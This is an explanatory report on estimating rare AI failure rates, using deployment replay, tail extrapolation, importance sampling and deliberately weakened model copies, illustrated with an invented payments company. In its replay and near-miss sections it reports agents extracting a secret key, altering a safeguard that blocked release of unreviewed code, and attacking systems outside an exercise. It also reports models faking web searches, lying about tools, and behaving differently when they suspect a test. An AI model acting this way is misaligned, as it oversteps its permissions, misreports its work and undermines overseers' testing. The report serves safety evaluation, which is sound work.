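In the top row, three of the six misses by the challenging-prompts test were ties. The test found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging-prompts test seven times out of ten.

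The top row is also hard to use before a release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change a lot. A manager would want to know how far to trust a prediction of a large change. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those, which is good enough for an early warning.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 10 when the observed rate is 15, or the reverse. The correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published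 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates don't change.

The formal comparison had a similar result. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times and in only three of the other nine. Five categories show the range, in cases per 100,000 answers:

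| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

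The formal score gives most weight to common behaviour. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and its gain on extremism was about 70 times smaller than either. The p-value of 0.66 is therefore very weak evidence of how well the method forecasts rare behaviour. It was also sensitive to a single entry, rising from 0.20 to 0.66 when the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 after seeing the outcomes.

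The simulation beat the challenging-prompts forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct that baseline, too, after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's requests have changed. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

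forecast / observed = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of changed traffic, with the model and the simulation held fixed. The right-hand bracket measures how far the simulation departs from the product, with the traffic held fixed. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can look perfect when changed traffic halves it and an unfaithful simulation doubles it.

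If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error in the calculator-hacking forecast, and the simulation accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation's error came mainly from generating the answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

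The choice of traffic still matters. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

OpenAI has since changed how it makes the forecasts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, it replayed the same kind of traffic through both the old and the new model and compared the two simulated rates. This cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. When OpenAI simulated the old model on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the software so much that it could not fairly check its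 earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. An operator that wants to check its forecasts should keep the old version of the software running until it has done so.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's answer may involve hundreds of actions, each of which depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original task. Recreating all of them as they were is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

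OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To make them realistic, it gives this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The simulator can also run commands in the copy of the code. Williams and colleagues tested the set-up on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff by asking a judge model to pick the real run from a pair of real and simulated runs. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When it had all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

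In the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model acting as judge picked the simulated run only about 42% of the time. The test also measures how plausible a run looks, and a plausible run may still miss a severe failure. When a Cursor agent deleted a live database, it had an access token, and nobody seems to have known everything the token allowed. A simulator working from the same records might well have answered the deletion command with "permission denied", and the replay would have looked safe.

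Models rarely recognise replayed chat traffic as a test, which gives it a clear advantage over purpose-built tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, both in real use and in simulations.

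The advantage may be smaller for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The comparison is loose because several models produced the original runs. Still, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

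### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, only modestly better than chance.

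Individual forecast errors vary widely around the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. In the main study, the average error for misaligned behaviour was 3.1 without that reasoning and 2.5 with it, although the difference could be due to chance.

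WildChat could help a customer compare chatbots before buying one. But it contains nothing like class D's payments, so the company would need its own records for those.

### Why replay stops short of the tail

OpenAI recommends the method for "non-tail risks" and says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replayed messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

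The invented company's severe failures mostly occur at rates below this floor. Class B's rate of one in 3,000,000 is 15 times lower than the floor, and class C's rate of one in 270,000 is slightly lower. Class D's rate of one in 60,000 is above the floor, but the company has only 60,000 class D tasks a year to replay.

These are residual rates, however, and a replay without the approval step or the live monitor measures something closer to the raw rate. Suppose that oversight stops 95% of severe failures in every class, and that the new model fails as often as the old one. A random sample of 200,000 of the company's tasks would then be expected to contain the following:

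| Task class | Tasks in the sample | Severe failures with oversight | Severe failures without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140,000 | unknown | unknown |
| B | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| C | 9,000 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Even without oversight, classes B to D together would produce only 1.3 severe failures. Sampling by class works much better. If the company replayed all 60,000 of last year's class D tasks without oversight, it should see about 20 severe failures. Replaying each task ten times would show how much the agent's behaviour varies on the same request, but it would not add any new requests.

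In a replay of all 12 million of the year's tasks, a grader that wrongly flagged one task in 10,000 would raise 1,200 false alarms alongside about 80 real attempts at severe failures. People could sort through these 1,280 cases, but they couldn't use the raw count to estimate the failure rate.

More computing power doesn't help with situations that the old traffic never contained. For example, people may give a better model harder work, or the company may connect it to new systems. OpenAI links the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company's systems, to very difficult exercises from a hacking benchmark, so replaying ordinary coding tasks would probably not have revealed the danger. In a replay of 54,218 staff tasks, the monitor never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest severity rating, reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But in simulated hacking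 exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the same model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access.

For rates below the floor, an operator needs tests that concentrate on dangerous cases, or extrapolation from more common behaviour.

### Near misses and new kinds of failure

Replay is more useful for events that are common enough to count. In the GPT-6 Astra test, OpenAI's monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of the 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally likely to trigger a flag. One agent, asked to investigate duplicate notifications, extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Another changed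 a safeguard that blocked it from releasing unreviewed code. The tools were simulated, so these actions did no harm and the company could treat events like them as near misses.

Some evidence suggests that such comparisons hold up in real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past traffic through it and predicted that it would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when its staff used the model, but did not publish the figures.

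Suppose the company replays its 60,000 class D tasks through both models and finds 20 attempts at severe failures with the old model and 44 with the new one. The new model's raw rate would be 2.2 times as high, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4. If the checks stopped the same share of attempts, the company should expect about two severe failures a year in class D instead of one. The replay is a far better basis for a decision than waiting a year to see whether the count goes from one to two. But the increase would be larger if the new model failed in ways that approvers are worse at spotting.

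The company should make this comparison separately for each class, because classes A and B account for 95% of its tasks and an improvement there could hide a deterioration in payments. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also groups the flagged runs by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action. These groups covered 86.4% of the flags. In some of the groups that had become more common, the agent treated existing work as its own or made changes when the user had only asked a question. Groups like these could add useful detail to the task classes, because the user's situation is known before the agent starts.

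An audit of replayed answers can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. The simulation was later off by a factor of 21 on the rate of the same behaviour, which suggests that an audit may find a new problem well before anyone can forecast its rate.

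For GPT-5.4, they calculated how common a new behaviour would have to be for an audit of real traffic to find it. They assumed that the auditor would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. To be 99.5% sure of at least ten cases, the expected number must be about 20, so in an audit of 700,000 conversations the behaviour must occur about once in 35,000. By the same standard, an audit of 60,000 class D tasks would reliably find only new behaviour that occurs at least once in 3,000 tasks. If oversight stops 95% of the class's attempted severe failures, all those attempts together occur about once in 3,000 tasks.

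Automated monitors also tend to underrate problems that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this by removing each known category in turn from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases one of the two highest severity ratings used in practice, but it gave fewer than half of them the highest. Since OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases with the higher ratings, they could have missed many new failures that the monitor had flagged. OpenAI is developing a way to pass unusual cases with lower ratings to its reviewers.

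## Controlled tests of rare failures

Testers have two ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by replaying traffic. They can measure how close each test case comes to failing and extrapolate to a larger number of cases, or they can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

### Forecasting the riskiest request

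One run of a test case shows only whether the model failed that time. If testers run the same case many times, they can estimate its elicitation probability p, the probability that one fixed input produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. A request with p = 0.001 will nearly always pass a single test, but it is 100 times as risky as a request with p = 0.00001. Anthropic's method for forecasting rare behaviour uses these differences:

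1. Draw M test inputs from the same source as the real ones and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(M + 1) of all inputs would reach. Call this fraction the survival, S.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points.
5. For a deployment with n inputs, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n. This is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), the forecast for the riskiest of the n inputs.

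The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which predicts that, for many distributions, scores in the upper tail become exponentially rarer as they increase. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the invented company tests 999 class D requests in a sandbox, without approvals, for one kind of severe failure, in which the agent sends more than $100,000 to the wrong account. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.00001. If the fitted line passes through both points, a is −4.51 and b is −15.62, using natural logarithms, and the line gives these values:

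| How rare the request is | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | 11.51 | −2.44 | 0.00001 |
| One in 1,000 (highest in the test) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.14 | −1.42 | 0.016 |
| One in 60,000 (forecast) | 2.79 | −1.02 | 0.062 |

The riskiest of the year's 60,000 requests should therefore have about a 6% chance of causing this failure, although no request in the test had more than a 0.1% chance. The forecast is sensitive to the highest probability in the test set. If that probability had been 0.3%, a line through the same two ranks would give a forecast of 18%, and if it had been 0.03%, the forecast would be 1.3%.

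To get the expected number of failures, the company has to add up the probabilities for all 60,000 requests, not just look at the riskiest one. On this line, the total is about 0.5 attempts a year before oversight, and the ten riskiest requests account for more than half of it. It would help reviewers to find those ten, but the forecast gives only their probable risk and doesn't identify them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

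Anthropic's main test, published in February 2025, concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They made each forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest scores, and compared it with a log-normal baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

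| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they give false reassurance, and the baseline produced twice as many of them.

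Measuring p took little compute in this test because the researchers mostly looked at one exact answer, such as a particular sentence about making chlorine gas. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, so a single pass through the model gives the probability of a given sentence. This probability doesn't include other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in each one. The forecasts in this experiment were also accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they were tested on cases where p was large enough to measure by repeated sampling.

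Anthropic also tested whether standing instructions, such as telling the model to be a health assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving options. The forecasts did well here too, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently when it has tools.

No forecast covered a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as its test, and the test and deployment inputs always came from the same source. Our company's forecast is for a deployment only 60 times as large as its test, well within the tested range. It is much less certain that next year's payment requests will resemble the 999 in the test.

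### Why a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions, they show that

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing types

The noise comes from the random choice of test inputs. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity could easily be one in 500 or one in 5,000. With ten points and the usual formula for S, this noise raises forecasts on average, which may partly explain why two-thirds of Anthropic's were too high. A different formula for S can remove the average bias, but forecasts would still vary from one random sample of inputs to another.

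A straight-line forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. This curvature in the tail is hard to detect from ten points that are close together.

A rare type of input can do the most damage. Suppose one class D request in 5,000 contains a hidden instruction from a fraudster, and the agent obeys it half the time. The test of 999 requests has an 82% chance of containing no such request, but the year's 60,000 would contain about 12. These would cause about six attempts a year, while the forecast for all requests combined was 0.5. Fitting the line differently can't fix this, because the scores of ordinary requests contain no information about the fraudulent ones.

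Forecasts may be too low more often for real traffic than the 34% rate in Anthropic's test suggests. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. Anthropic's queries for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably more alike than messages from thousands of different people.

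### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model further to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can meet this objective by becoming uniformly dangerous, which makes it more predictable. In one version without safeguards, training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a score.

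Schwarzer and Niekum tried this method on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Adversarial prompts that were especially good at extracting the password made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 inputs usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (roughly eight in the error itself), while ordinary safety training on the same inputs reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

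The advantage was smaller in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to get a better score cut it by a factor of 15. The method did better only after a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

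Schwarzer and Niekum also developed a gentler version for developers who want to change the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new test sets, but total squared error fell by a factor of only 3.2. This result may be closer to what a developer could expect from real traffic.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none, so the trained model had not learned to leak it later. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on the much larger models that companies use as agents.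 A company that rents its model usually couldn't apply the method.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling doesn't assume that a line continues. Testers draw more of the cases that are likely to fail, then give each result a weight that undoes the change. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from N tests is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

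where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A case that the test makes 50 times as common counts for one-fiftieth. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every kind of failure that occurs in real use.

Suppose 1% of class D requests involve a change to a supplier's bank details. The company runs 2,000 tests without oversight, half on these requests and half on others. Each test with changed bank details has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 33 of the tests with changed details fail and none of the others do, the estimated raw rate is 33 × 0.02/2,000, or about one in 3,000. This is the raw rate assumed earlier for a company whose oversight stops 95% of severe failures. A random sample of 2,000 requests would have had about an even chance of containing no failures.

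A single failure among the ordinary requests would have raised the estimate fourfold, because its weight of 1.98 equals that of 99 failures with changed bank details. Even with no such failure in 1,000 tests, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.003 among ordinary requests, nine times the whole estimate. The company therefore has a fairly good estimate of the risk it already suspected, from changed bank details, but knows little about the risk from ordinary requests.

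Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this trade-off in a formula. Let μ be the true failure rate, r the failure rate in the test, and χ² a measure of how unevenly the test amplifies different failures. Then

variance of the estimate = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The part with (1 − r) falls as failures become more common in the test, and the part with χ² grows as the failures' weights become more uneven. For a failure with μ = 10⁻⁴, direct sampling gives r = μ and χ² = 0, so the bracket is about 10,000. If a test raises the failure rate to 20% and amplifies every kind of failure equally, the bracket falls to 4, and the test needs 2,500 times fewer samples for the same precision. If χ² is 100 at the same failure rate, the bracket is 504 and the reduction is only about 20-fold.

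A common precaution is to draw some test cases from the original distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it searches for inputs that make models fail. If a tenth of the cases come from the original distribution, no case's weight can exceed ten. This limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but doesn't make that failure any more likely to appear in the test.

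### From single tokens to whole answers

Work on language models began with a simple problem, estimating how often a random input would make a small model produce one particular token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 passes through the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens. Importance sampling did best, outperforming methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate from it.

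Those other methods may still be useful where no search can find a failing input. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given code is practically impossible, but if codes are effectively random, it's easy to calculate how often that code should occur. A model that misbehaves only on a secret signal might present a similar problem. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the better of the two methods treats parts of the model's internal values as independent when they may only be uncorrelated, which can bias its estimates.

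Wu and Hilton varied the input and kept the output deterministic, whereas Angell and colleagues kept each input fixed and sampled many answers to it. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 18%.

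To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering signal to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the weights stable, they could mix the two models or switch to the original partway through an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers sampled directly would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

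The estimated risk for one wording of a request was also a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. The smallest estimates are uncertain, because the comparison runs of 10,000 answers can't confirm a probability of one in a million. But a probability of 19% is easy to check, and fresh samples confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner. The invented company therefore has a reason to test several phrasings of each standard payment request.

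Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This test was easy because the random split put rewrites of nearly every original request in both groups.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from physics that needs only a model's outputs. The paper uses it to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes very hard-to-read text. The method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours hard-to-read text. It gradually strengthens this bias, then combines all the samples, weighting them to recover the model's original frequencies.

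According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the method used about 8 million stories to reach text that should occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Nobody could check that figure by direct sampling. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100% when calculated from the full runs instead of half of each, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. The method also needs a measure that varies gradually, such as reading difficulty. Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested it on events with independently known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it found none.

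### Using a less safe version of the model

Developers often have an earlier or altered version of a model that fails much more frequently. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri used a copy of the open model Qwen 3 4B altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They blended the copy's token probabilities with the original's in different proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share rose. If a blend with 40% of the original complied 10% of the time and one with 60% complied 1% of the time, extending the line would give a rate of 0.01% for the original.

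The 30-fold reduction in rollouts (sampled runs) is for a narrower task than estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had never complied with in 100 tries and predicted whether it would comply at least once in 100,000. Their method distinguished the requests it would comply with from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This helps decide which requests need more testing, but a method can rank requests well and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew all its samples from the altered model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights.

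Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates themselves. One of their tasks is to write code that compares two secret keys without revealing anything through the time it takes. An ordinary comparison is a security flaw, and after training on secure code the model rarely writes one. ALE works in three steps:

1. Amplify: reverse the change that safety training made to the token probabilities, and go further in that direction until failures are common.
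2. Locate: sample answers at different strengths without grading them, and use the overall change in the model's behaviour to choose a strength at which the failure rate should still follow a straight line.
3. Estimate: grade 1,024 answers at that strength. The share of failures gives one point on the line. The slope comes from how quickly the probability of each failing answer changes with the strength.

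On the key-comparison task, 124 of 1,024 amplified answers (12%) failed. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away on the strength scale. With a slope of 1.5 per step, its failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. These last figures are only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on the slope. A slope of 1.7 would cut the rate to about a third.

ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counts for 37 of 41 targets. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. On short expressions, ALE needed about a quarter as many graded answers as importance sampling with a graded pilot, but nearly as many answers overall. The saving matters most when grading is expensive, for example if people had to judge each run.

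The same 1,024 answers also give an importance-sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two approaches. The result depended on whether the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one. The table shows five of the 12 targets that involved whole functions. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count.

| Share of real failures whose code also appeared in the amplified sample | Failure rate from direct count | Extrapolation, ratio to count | Importance sampling, ratio to count |
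|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of only 0.008 to 0.02 times the true rate. The low estimate and narrow interval would have falsely reassured an analyst. The interval reflects variation among the failures in the sample and can't account for kinds of failure that never appeared. An analyst also can't look up the share in the left-hand column, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. A large disagreement between the two estimates is at least a warning.

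Yang and colleagues instead train the model to fail more often while penalising changes that would make the weights uneven. They estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion on GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In the setting where estimates were easiest to verify, which required given tokens to appear in the text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for the rarest events, even when training was included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error was typically below 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, in 95% of repeated runs. That is a large error for most purposes, but small enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

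### What the methods require

The methods differ in the access and information they need, which rules out several of them for a company that rents a model.

| Method | What testers must have | Access to the model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast | An elicitation probability for every test input | Token probabilities or many repeated runs | Single answers, multiple-choice questions |
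| Angell and colleagues | Examples of safe and unsafe answers | Weights | Single answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | A score that rises gradually towards the rare outcome | Answers only | Children's stories of 100 tokens |
| Pernice and Aranguri | A less safe version | Token probabilities of both versions | Single answers |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | A version from before or earlier in safety training | Token probabilities of both versions | Short pieces of code |
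| Yang and colleagues | A trainable signal related to the failure | Weights | Text from two small models |

All of these methods need a reliable grader, because false alarms can outnumber rare failures, as they can in replayed traffic. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, importance sampling would estimate a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ even for a model that never fails. Given 10,000 harmless answers per request, the same grader would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, so some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues counted may be false alarms. The 18% figure for Olmo suggests that their grader raises fewer false alarms than this, at least on that model's answers. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using failures that a program can check.

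The company could also check many payments automatically. A sandbox can record whether more than $100,000 went to an account that isn't on the approved list, so no language model has to judge the agent's intentions. Checking automatically whether an outgoing message would cause a severe loss is much harder.

The test inputs also have to represent real work, or the testers must know how to reweight them. In the password game, drawing the test set only from the mildest kind of prompt raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a violation per turn of conversation when a given fraction of users are hostile, but testers still have to supply that fraction. The company's estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ assumes that 1% of class D requests involve new bank details. If the true share were 3%, the raw rate would be three times as high. The company can check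 the share by counting these requests in its own records.

### Agents that act over many steps

None of these studies estimates how often a language-model agent with tools causes a severe failure during a long task. The closest is Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld study, in which an agent takes a sequence of actions. But the gridworld is small enough for a program to calculate exactly how much worse each route is than the best one. They also improved forecasts using scores from only one to 16 sampled attempts per maze, which is closer to the data a tester of real agents would have. Pernice and Aranguri believe their method would work for conversations with many turns, but they haven't tested it.

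The mathematics of importance sampling extends easily to many steps. Angell and colleagues give a formula in which the weight for a whole conversation is the product of the weights for the model's turns. The probabilities of the user's replies and of tool responses cancel out because these follow the same rules whichever version of the model is acting. But small differences between the versions multiply. If the original model is 1% more likely than the test version to write each token, the weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. An agent's run may contain many thousands of tokens, and a single run with a huge weight could then determine the whole estimate.

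Repeated runs are slow for agents too. At ten minutes a task, 1,000 parallel copies would take 69 days to run each of the company's 999 test requests 10,000 times. That would produce about ten failures on the riskiest request (p = 0.001) and probably none on the tenth riskiest. Testers could save time by stopping early on requests that look safe, as Anthropic suggests, but the forecast needs the ten highest scores.

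Splitting a rare failure into stages may suit agents better. Suppose that in a group of risky payment requests, the agent accepts a forged invoice once in 50 runs, skips the check on the bank details in one of 20 such cases, and then splits the payment to get under a limit in one of ten of those. The full failure happens once in 10,000 runs, so observing it directly takes many runs. Testers can instead save the state of the sandbox each time the agent reaches a stage, restart many copies from there, and multiply the three rates. A few hundred runs per stage would give a rough estimate. Engineers have long used such methods, and according to *SCARCE*, one of them needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling would need ten million samples to produce 100 failures.

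Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to text. They pause the model partway through its answers and give more of the remaining samples to the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Every sample comes from the original model, so they don't have to train an unsafe version. Testers of an agent could similarly copy runs that had reached a dangerous state, such as those in which the agent had opened a forged invoice. Unless they also kept enough runs that looked safe, they would miss failures that cause the same loss in another way, such as the agent misreading the amount on a genuine invoice.

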